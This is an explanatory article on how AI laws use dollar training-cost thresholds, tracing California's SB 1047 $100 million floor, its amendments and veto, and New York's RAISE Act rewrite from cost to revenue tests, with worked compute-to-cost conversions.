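# Dollar training-cost thresholds in AI legislation

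## What is a training-cost threshold?

A training-cost threshold is a dollar amount used to decide which AI developers a law covers. A developer takes on the law's duties if the computation used to train its model costs more than that amount. The best-known threshold is $100 million, from California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. New York's legislators put the same figure in the first version of their RAISE Act.

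Laws on the most powerful AI models are meant to cover those that could, say, help somebody build a biological weapon. Nobody can test a model for that before it exists, yet some of the duties start earlier. SB 1047, whose full text the legislation archive AGORA reproduces as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down promptly and a written safety protocol before training began. A developer can meet such a duty only if it knows, while still planning, that the duty applies. Drafters therefore use a proxy, a number that a developer can know early and that rises, at least roughly, with what the model can do.

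SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year. The considerations set by the law, which the department lists on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, include how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. LawAI, a think tank that works on law and AI, adds that a threshold should correlate with the risk or benefit at stake, and accepts that any threshold will eventually go out of date. No available measure does well on all of these criteria. For example, outsiders can often check a company's revenue, but they can infer little from it about the company's next model.

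### The units

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Each operation, such as a single multiplication, is one FLOP (floating-point operation). The figure 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, recurs in American bills. Chip makers use FLOPS, which is easily confused with FLOP, to measure speed in operations per second. A teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second.

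Developers mostly train on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Cloud companies usually price rented computing power by the GPU-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour. No chip runs at peak speed for a whole training run, because it sometimes has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. A run's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves.

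Developers can use an existing model to make a new one through fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which SB 1047 defines as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". Distillation trains a smaller model with the help of a larger one, often on the larger model's outputs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text of the RAISE Act as it first passed, describes the smaller model as having "similar or equivalent capabilities". Because the new model can come close to the original at a small part of the price, a $100 million threshold alone would miss it. The first RAISE Act therefore had a separate $5 million threshold for distilled models, and SB 1047 had a $10 million threshold for fine-tuned ones.

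### Four kinds of trigger

AI statutes and bills use four kinds of numerical threshold. A compute threshold counts the operations used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 operations. A training-cost threshold measures what the operations would cost. Under SB 1047, a newly trained model counted as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A revenue test is based on the developer's revenue. Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that trains a model above 10^26 operations becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar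 year. A spending test counts the company's spending on AI in general, not just on training one model. In the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, a large frontier developer is one with at least $1 billion of "AI-related development expenditures" over the preceding 36 months and revenues above $50 million.

SB 1047 set a $100 million cost floor in addition to its compute threshold, and a model had to meet both to be covered. The floor could therefore exclude models that met the compute threshold, but it could not add models that fell below it. A model that cost $300 million to train but used fewer than 10^26 operations would not have been covered.

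Training cost and total AI spending are both measured in dollars, but they cover different things. In the first RAISE Act, "compute cost" meant only the computing power for a model's final training run, priced at published cloud rates in the United States. It excluded researchers' salaries and the experiments that led up to the run. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, which would seem to include most of an AI laboratory's spending. A company could far exceed a $1 billion spending threshold without ever having trained a model that cost $100 million.

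A threshold can be based on a model's training operations or training cost, or on a company's revenue or total AI spending. After the SB 1047 veto, an expert group that Newsom convened favored measuring the model. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group cautioned that thresholds based on developer properties such as headcount might miss important players, and thought training compute might be the most attractive option. LawAI agreed, at least for now, but said lawmakers should combine compute with other measures.

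California's SB 53 uses both computation and revenue thresholds. Training computation determines which models the law covers, and every developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report on it and report critical safety incidents. Revenue determines which developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the act's opening findings, the aim is to follow the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

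### From operations to dollars

The operation count and the training cost describe the same run, and a short formula converts one into the other:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly price

Peak speed is in operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, so the bracket gives the number of operations one chip actually performs in an hour. Dividing the size of the run by that number gives GPU-hours, and multiplying the GPU-hours by the rental price gives the cost in dollars.

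This example uses a training run of exactly 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip that is no longer the company's newest. It assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The utilisation and price are round numbers for illustration, and either could be quite different in a real run.

1. One chip completes 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 operations in an hour, or about 1.42 × 10^18.
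2. The run needs 10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18), or about 70 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 30,000 chips would take a little over three months.
3. At $2 an hour, the bill comes to about $140 million.

On these assumptions, a model that just reaches the compute threshold costs well over $100 million to train. The same run would cost $100 million if chips rented for about $1.42 an hour. (The digits match those in step 1 because $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar per 10^18.) Above that price, the cost floor has no effect, because every model trained with more than 10^26 operations on this hardware costs more than $100 million. Below it, some models over the compute threshold cost less than $100 million and are exempt, so the reach of a law like SB 1047 depends on chip rental prices.

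NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS for BFLOAT16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that the asterisk beside this figure means "with sparsity", and that the speed without sparsity is half. Sparsity is a mode in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a regular pattern. Ordinary training runs don't normally use it, so the formula uses 989 teraFLOPS. Using 1,979 would give a cost of about $70 million and lead to the wrong conclusion that the model fell under the threshold.

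A developer can also legitimately cut the cost to $70 million by using 8-bit numbers throughout the run. The H100 processes these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the run would need half the GPU-hours at the same utilisation. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both count integer and floating-point operations regardless of how many bits each one handles, so the operation count would stay at 10^26. Utilisation also affects the cost, but less. The original run costs about $187 million at 30% utilisation and about $112 million at 50%.

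With the same inputs, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations comes to about $14 million, a tenth of the American figure. SB 1047's compute threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, comes to about $42 million, so the $10 million cost condition beside it would have excluded models only if the rental price had fallen below 48 cents an hour. The first RAISE Act's $5 million threshold for distilled models had no operation count of its own. At $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a twenty-fifth of 10^26.

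European officials use parts of this conversion in reverse, to estimate the number of operations. *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, by the law firm BCLP, describes Commission guidance that lets a developer estimate its operations by tracking GPU use or calculate them from the model's architecture. *Annex XIII* (2024) to the AI Act, in Better Regulation's copy, sets criteria for designating a model as risky and lists the estimated cost of training as one possible indicator of how much computation the training used. SB 1047 instead made training cost a condition in its own right.

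### The main measures

Of the seven entries below, only SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act have a training-cost threshold. SB 1047 was vetoed on 29 September 2024, according to LegiScan's record of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), described the new definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from SB 53.

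Illinois came next, with an act signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls its thresholds "materially identical" to those of the other two states. Later that month, the FRONTIER Act returned to counting dollars spent, this time across the whole company; LegiScan's entry for *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to committee on 23 July. In Europe, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

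| Measure | Status | Trigger for the model | Trigger for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Veto on 29 September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; for fine-tuning a covered model, at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | None |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | Passage in June 2025, signature on 19 December 2025, repeal by the 2026 amendment | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; for a model distilled from such a model, over $5 million | Over $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models |
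| SB 53 (California) | Signature on 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | For heavier duties: revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Signature on 27 March 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signature on 6 July 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
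| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Introduction on 23 July 2026 | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Over 36 months, large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; very large: revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| AI Act (European Union) | Duties for general-purpose models in effect since 2 August 2025 | Presumption of high impact above 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate models | None |

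## Why did California's SB 1047 add a $100 million floor?

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 with a compute threshold but no dollar threshold. He added a separate $100 million condition on 5 June, after the Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 and before the Assembly voted. He said the change was meant to reassure startups. The law firm Akin Gump had already used the figure the day after the bill's introduction, when it noted in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that systems at the compute threshold "would cost over $100 million to train".

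The definition of a covered model took five main forms that year. The dates of the later versions come from LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

| Version | New model | Fine-tuned copy of a covered model | Figures an agency could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance | A derivative of the original, however heavy the fine-tuning | None |
| 16 April | Over 10^26 operations, or enough to match a 2024 model of that size | Same | None |
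| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | A separate model if fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original's operations | None |
| 20 June | Same | A covered model in its own right from 3 × 10^25 operations | Compute figures, from 2027 |
| August (final) | Same | Same, if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million | Compute figures, from 2027 |

### From capability to cost

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) used 10^26 operations as a marker for a level of ability. The bill's duties would still have applied to a developer who reached that level with less computation, because the definition included any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It also included a model that fell short on one particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

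The words "in 2024" caused some confusion because a reader could take them to limit the bill to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, says in a footnote that the words had survived an earlier edit by accident and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. Two weeks later, the April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used them more usefully in its capability test, which compared a model with one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This fixed the standard at the 2024 level, so a developer in 2028 would have had to compare its model with a large model from 2024 rather than with its current rivals.

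The California Legislature's marked-up text shows that on 5 June Wiener struck out the bill's compute and capability tests, either of which had been enough to cover a model. Under the new definition, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations, and that computation had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. People often describe this as changing an "or" to an "and", which is correct, but the amendment also replaced the capability test with a cost test.

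Suppose a developer in 2026 has better training methods and needs only 4 × 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. The April text covers the new model and the June text does not, whatever it cost. Now suppose another developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations on chips so cheap that the run costs $90 million. The April text covers this model on its operation count alone, but the June text exempts it because of its cost. Better training methods would therefore have brought more models under the bill each year with the April text, but not with the June text. Cheaper computing would have removed models from the June text's coverage.

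Under the earlier, wider definition, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a model that performed no better than another model already known to lack hazardous capabilities. The exemption lasted only two weeks after the June 5 amendment narrowed the definition. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers had to decide whether a model was safe enough for the exemption before they had trained it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, accepted that this was confusing and proposed abolishing the exemption. Without it, the bill relied on the thresholds alone to exclude harmless models.

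### The case for a dollar figure

Wiener announced the change at a town hall, as reported in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. "I want this to be light touch," he said, stressing that he was not targeting people who make smaller models. Speaking beside him for Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, Ari Kagan said the definition was meant for an "extraordinarily small number of companies" that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. (In California, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and often helps write it.) In a statement on the amendments, quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener contrasted these "well-resourced developers" with startups, which would stay "free to innovate without any new burdens".

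Given training prices at the time, the sponsors don't seem to have expected the floor to exclude any models above the compute threshold at first. Their FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, describes models above 10^26 operations as ones "which would cost over $100,000,000 to train". Encode Justice, another sponsor, told the Assembly much the same.

The $100 million floor could still be useful, for two reasons. First, it was easier to understand than a compute threshold. A founder or a university department knows whether it is about to spend $100 million on a single training run, but may have no feel for 10^26 operations. The sponsors did not make exactly this argument, though their public material relied heavily on the dollar figure. Second, the floor offered assurance that the threshold would not change without new legislation, a point the Assembly committee made explicitly.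 In an analysis meant to correct what it called misconceptions about the bill, the committee's first argument that the requirements were "not onerous" was that they applied only above $100 million. It wrote that the figure was "baked into" the definition and that only future legislation could alter it.

### Who could change which number

That promise mattered more because the same committee's amendments let a new Frontier Model Division reset the compute thresholds from 2027. The committee explained why the thresholds might need to fall or rise. It said the most advanced models of the day used about 10^25 operations and were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but better data and designs might one day make a model of that size dangerous. Alternatively, models of 10^26 operations might prove harmless, in which case testing all of them would overwhelm the regulator needlessly.

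Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill in August and gave its power to set the compute figures to the existing Government Operations Agency. The final text required the agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the date, the original compute figures would stay in force until it acted. The agency could not change the dollar figures, which would rise each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. With 3% inflation, $100 million would become $103 million.

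The agency had more power to narrow the bill's coverage than to widen it. It could raise the compute threshold as far as the evidence justified, which would exempt more models. It could also lower the threshold, but the bill would still cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train. On the earlier H100 assumptions, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would not have brought in any more models.

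The committee's own example, a model trained with 10^25 operations, falls into this gap. Training it costs about a seventh of the floor, so even if such models became dangerous, the agency could not have covered them by changing its compute threshold. The committee recognized a milder form of the problem, writing that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if the price of a 10^26 run dropped below $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, expected the price to drop that far by 2027 and concluded that the agency would be able to raise the thresholds but not lower them.

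Only the legislature could therefore extend the bill to cheaper models. This protected startups from a future regulator who might want to cover them, but it also meant that covering cheap, dangerous models would require another bill.

### The $10 million figure for fine-tuning

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain a model whose weights have been published. Early versions of SB 1047 treated any modified copy as a derivative, however much work someone else had put into it, and required the original developer to guard against what derivatives might do. Companies that released open models could therefore have been responsible for systems they had barely helped to make.

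The 25% rule of 5 June moved responsibility to the fine-tuner after a certain point, but the fine-tuner needed to know how much computation the original model had taken. The Assembly committee replaced it with a flat 3 × 10^25 operations, but had doubts about that number as well. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI had also said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. Under the flat threshold, the original developer would remain responsible for the model's safety through any retraining up to nearly a third of the smallest covered run, and the committee was not sure that this was possible.

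Its solution was to let the agency adjust the fine-tuning threshold too. But the agency could then lower the threshold, which might give small fine-tuners the same duties as developers. The August amendments addressed this by adding the $10 million condition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the third sponsor, explained the condition as protection for the open-source ecosystem. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "no government agency is able to change this threshold". Fine-tuners also only had to count their own computation, since they might not know how much fine-tuning an open model had already had.

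At 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost far more than $10 million, so the new figure, like the $100 million floor, limited what the agency could do later.

The drafters seem to have made a mistake in the clause on fine-tuning. The sponsors meant the original developer to remain responsible for a cheaply fine-tuned copy. But in the final text, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one, so nobody had duties for it. A court might well have read the clause as the sponsors intended, but the governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to interpret it.

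### Did the floor answer the opponents?

The amendment did not end startups' opposition. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described entrepreneurs "ramping up" their efforts to stop the bill. The same month, the startup investor Y Combinator sent a letter signed by more than 100 startups. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports that the letter argued responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools" and not with developers, an objection that no cost threshold could resolve.

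The floor worked well for limiting who would have duties. A company that never spent $100 million on a training run, or $10 million on fine-tuning a model of that class, would have had no duties as a developer, though it might have had some if it rented out a very large computing cluster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, still argued that the fine-tuning category could include many small open-source developers, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. That seems unlikely under the final text, because a fine-tuner had to start from a covered model, spend more than $10 million and perform at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which few small developers could do.

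The opponents had better arguments about indirect effects. Many startups build on models that larger companies give away. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would be liable for later uses they could not control, and so would be less willing to release models openly. The floor did not address this concern, because the companies that release the largest open models are the ones that spend more than $100 million. Other amendments helped somewhat. The duty to shut down a model covered only copies under the developer's control, and by August a developer was responsible only for harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled".

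The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that the bill would entrench the largest companies by discouraging newcomers from training their own models. The floor removed most of that worry for newcomers whose models cost less than $100 million to train, but it did not help a startup that had raised enough money for one training run above the floor. That startup would have had the same duties as Google, because the threshold depended on the cost of the model, not the size of the company. Mowshowitz dismissed this complaint because he thought anyone spending $100 million on computing could afford to comply.

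### The complaint from supporters

Mowshowitz was also the sharpest critic among those who thought the amendment weakened the bill. In a post on the June changes, *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz welcomed the 25% rule but wrote that the new "and" in the definition "makes my heart sink". The old definition would have grown stricter over time, while the new one would loosen as computing became cheaper. Mowshowitz thought the $100 million figure would soon be the only threshold that mattered.

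The best reason not to worry too much, also from the same post, is that the largest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a model, so any model just under the floor would be well behind the frontier. Its developer could probably have claimed the limited duty exemption under the old rules anyway, so the floor would spare it only some paperwork. This argument holds only if models behind the frontier aren't dangerous. If a model that was advanced in 2024 is dangerous in absolute terms, an equally capable model built later for $30 million is dangerous too, even if much larger models exist by then. The April definition, with its fixed 2024 standard, would have covered the cheaper model, at least until its developer showed that it qualified for the exemption.

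Mowshowitz kept supporting the bill, and in August called it the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get. The legislature gave final approval on 29 August.

### The veto

A month later, Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message* and mainly criticized its thresholds. He wrote that the key question was whether to regulate based on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model" or on a system's actual risks.

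Newsom thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not name a threshold he would have preferred.

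Wiener replied the same day, saying that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that he would have welcomed such advice while there was still time to make changes. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz criticized the idea of regulating uses, arguing that once a dangerous system exists, the state can prohibit certain uses but has no way to enforce the prohibition. Kagan had made a similar point at the town hall, saying that using AI to build a bioweapon is already illegal and that another prohibition would not deter a terrorist group.

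Newsom was right to worry about smaller models, and the June amendment had made the problem worse. The February definition would have covered a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one. But that definition was based on general performance, so it would probably still have missed a small model built only for a task such as designing viruses. To cover such models, a law needs either a test of specific dangerous abilities, which a developer can't run before training, or a threshold so low that it also covers the startups the floor was meant to protect.

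The objection about basic functions is weaker. SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer of a model, not on a business that used the model to sort its email. Those duties concerned mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Such harms don't depend much on the setting, because a general-purpose model that can help with a bioweapon can do so through an ordinary chat window.

In its final report in June 2025, the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto called training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's development cost, but said it was best combined with other metrics.

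## What happened to the cost test in New York's RAISE Act?

In June 2025, the month Newsom's expert group reported, New York's legislature passed a bill with the same $100 million training-cost threshold as the one he had vetoed. The Senate approved it almost unanimously on 12 June, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The cost test lasted nine months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it, and the rewritten act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no training-cost test.

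### The test in the bill that passed

The June text, as printed by the New York State Senate, used SB 1047's test for new models. A model counted as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model distilled from one that met this test also counted if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models. Such a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a biological weapon.

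The $100 million floor for a single model limited the bill to very expensive training runs. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who introduced the bill, described its target by company size, saying in a release on the New York State Senate's website that it required "the largest companies to have a safety plan".

Without the distillation clause, a laboratory could have kept a very large model private and sold only a smaller model distilled from it, which the act would not have covered. The clause exempted distilled models that cost less than $5 million to train.

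The $100 million total mattered only to a company that had trained nothing but distilled models, because anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent more than that on a single run. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a leading laboratory's model would have trained a frontier model, but it would not be a large developer and would have no duties under the act until it had made 17 such models. The laboratory would have duties for a $6 million copy that it made itself.

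The distillation clause mainly extended the duties of companies already under the act to their smaller models. It did very little about outsiders who cheaply reproduce a leading model's abilities, arguably the more worrying case. The larger model being distilled also had to meet the main test itself, so a model distilled from another distilled model was outside the clause, however capable it was.

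Unlike SB 1047, the bill had no separate rule for fine-tuning, no inflation adjustment and no agency with the power to reset the figures, so only the legislature could have changed them.

### How the figures moved

Gounardes introduced the bill on 27 March 2025, and the Senate printed two revisions before the vote. The coverage test and the fines changed as follows.

| Version | New model | Distilled model | Company | Maximum fine, first and later violations |
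|---|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced (S 6953) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Any cost | One frontier model costing over $5 million, and over $100 million in total | 5% and 15% of total compute cost |
| First revision (S 6953-A) | Same | Any cost | Same | $10 million and $30 million |
| As passed (S 6953-B) | Same | Over $5 million | One frontier model, and over $100 million in total | Same |
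| As amended in 2026 (S 8828) | General-purpose model over 10^26 operations, whatever the cost | No separate rule | For heavier duties: revenue over $500 million | $1 million and $3 million |

In the bill as introduced in the New York State Senate, the $5 million threshold was part of the test for which companies counted as large developers, where it had almost no effect. A company that met the $100 million total could have failed the $5 million condition only by making at least 21 distilled models that cost no more than $5 million each. Distilled models had no minimum cost, so a large developer would have needed a safety protocol before releasing even a small one that cost $50,000. The final revision moved the $5 million threshold to the definition of a distilled frontier model, so such inexpensive models no longer required a protocol.

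The original New York State Senate bill also used training cost to set fines. The attorney general could have sought up to 5% of a developer's total spending on computation for its frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15% for later ones. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million. The first revision replaced the percentages with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. These equal the original maximums for a company that had spent $200 million, so the change lowered the maximum fines for companies that had spent more.

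The original bill required each large developer to report its total compute cost to the attorney general every year so that the percentages could be applied. The first revision also dropped this reporting requirement. A company's duties still depended on its training costs, but the bill no longer gave the state a routine way to learn those costs.

The timing of the duties also changed. Both earlier versions required a company to write a safety protocol before starting a run that would make it a large developer, so it would have had to forecast the cost. The bill that passed dropped this rule, and its main duties began before deployment, by which time a developer would know how much computation it had used. The final revision also limited compute cost to the final training run.

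### Signed in December, rewritten in March

A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot rewrite it. When she wants changes, she often negotiates them with legislative leaders, signs the bill as it stands and relies on the legislature to pass the agreed changes in its next session. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

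Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with its compute-cost thresholds still in place, and issued a statement that BillTrack50 lists as approval memo 76. By 2 January, the National Law Review was explaining that agreed amendments would replace these with a $500 million revenue threshold. The legislature then passed the amending bill, S 8828, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

The first act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. The amendment postponing it to January 2027 came eight days later, so on paper New York seems to have had a $100 million training-cost threshold in force for about a week.

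### Why the cost test went

Hochul's memo is the best evidence of what she wanted. She objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She may have meant the cost test, which left each developer to make its own reasonable assessment of cloud prices, but the changes she described were about other things. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes them at more length. Developers would publish safety frameworks with standardized criteria. They would report critical incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, and could explain the limits of their knowledge when somebody else had modified the model.

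The legislature gave a similar explanation. The closing findings of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" because developers' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent. When Hochul signed it, she praised a standard that would hold "the biggest developers accountable", as quoted by Davis Polk. None of this explains why revenue should replace training cost.

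Lawyers usually explain the removal of the cost test as part of aligning the act with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the amendments met Hochul's concerns by bringing the act into line with SB 53, which fits with the definition Cooley noticed was almost word for word the same as California's. This explanation seems the most likely, because if New York adopted California's definitions wholesale, the cost test would have gone with the old ones without anyone needing to object to it specifically.

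On the day Hochul signed the first act, Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, thanked her and called alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The group wanted clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states while Congress had not acted. Its statement is evidence that the industry wanted alignment, but not that lobbying produced the change, and the group did not single out the cost test. There is even less evidence that officials found the dollar figures too hard to apply. That explanation is plausible, given how much the first act left to developers' judgment, but neither Hochul, in her list of changes, nor the legislature, in its closing findings, mentioned the problem.

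### Who left and who entered

Like SB 53, the new act has two levels of duties. Every "frontier developer" must report on its models and on safety incidents, and must avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" must also publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, register, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

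The change most benefited companies that spend heavily but have little revenue. For example, a laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors, trained a $300 million model and earned $40 million was a large developer under the first act, with the full set of duties. Under the new act it is an ordinary frontier developer. It has to report incidents, but the attorney general can seek fines only from large frontier developers, so the act states no fine for breaching the lighter duties.

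The act no longer covers specialised models or distilled models below 10^26 operations, including those that the largest companies make. The first act applied to any AI model that met its thresholds, while the new one applies only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A $150 million model built purely for designing proteins could have met the old definition but would probably not meet the new one. Newsom had worried about specialised systems in his veto message, though he had smaller ones in mind.

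The new act also covers cheap models above the compute threshold. Under the earlier H100 assumptions, a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit numbers costs about $77 million. The first act exempted that model, but the new one makes its developer a frontier developer, or a large frontier developer if its revenue is high enough. A company with $600 million in revenue could therefore go from no duties to the full set without changing its model.

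Two other changes also widen the act. The new definition adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) to the original run, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 4 × 10^25 afterwards is now over the threshold. The first act did not say whether to add the two together. The new act also applies to a developer that has only started training a frontier model, whereas a large developer under the first act had to have finished training one.

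A startup that fine-tunes somebody else's very large model probably doesn't count as a frontier developer. The definition refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the startup counts only its own computing operations. The new act also drops the old rule that passed duties to anyone who bought a model outright.

The first act excluded accredited universities doing academic research, wherever they were. The new exemption covers those "in New York State" and Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. A university in Massachusetts could now be a frontier developer if it had enough chips to train a frontier model and the model operated in New York.

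### Which test applies in 2027?

Some legal guides still describe the cost test that the legislature repealed. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* says that the act combines a technical benchmark with "per-model and aggregate training spend thresholds" and advises companies to assess New York separately from California. Its description of the test fits the act that Hochul signed in December 2025, but not the version that takes effect in January 2027.

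The amended RAISE Act no longer has a cost test. It does not define compute cost or distillation, and its definition of a frontier model contains no dollar figure. The only dollar amount that determines who has which duties is the $500 million revenue threshold.

More recent coverage sometimes errs in the other direction. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) summarized the act as covering companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company of that size has duties under the act only if it has also trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Smaller companies that train such models also have some duties.

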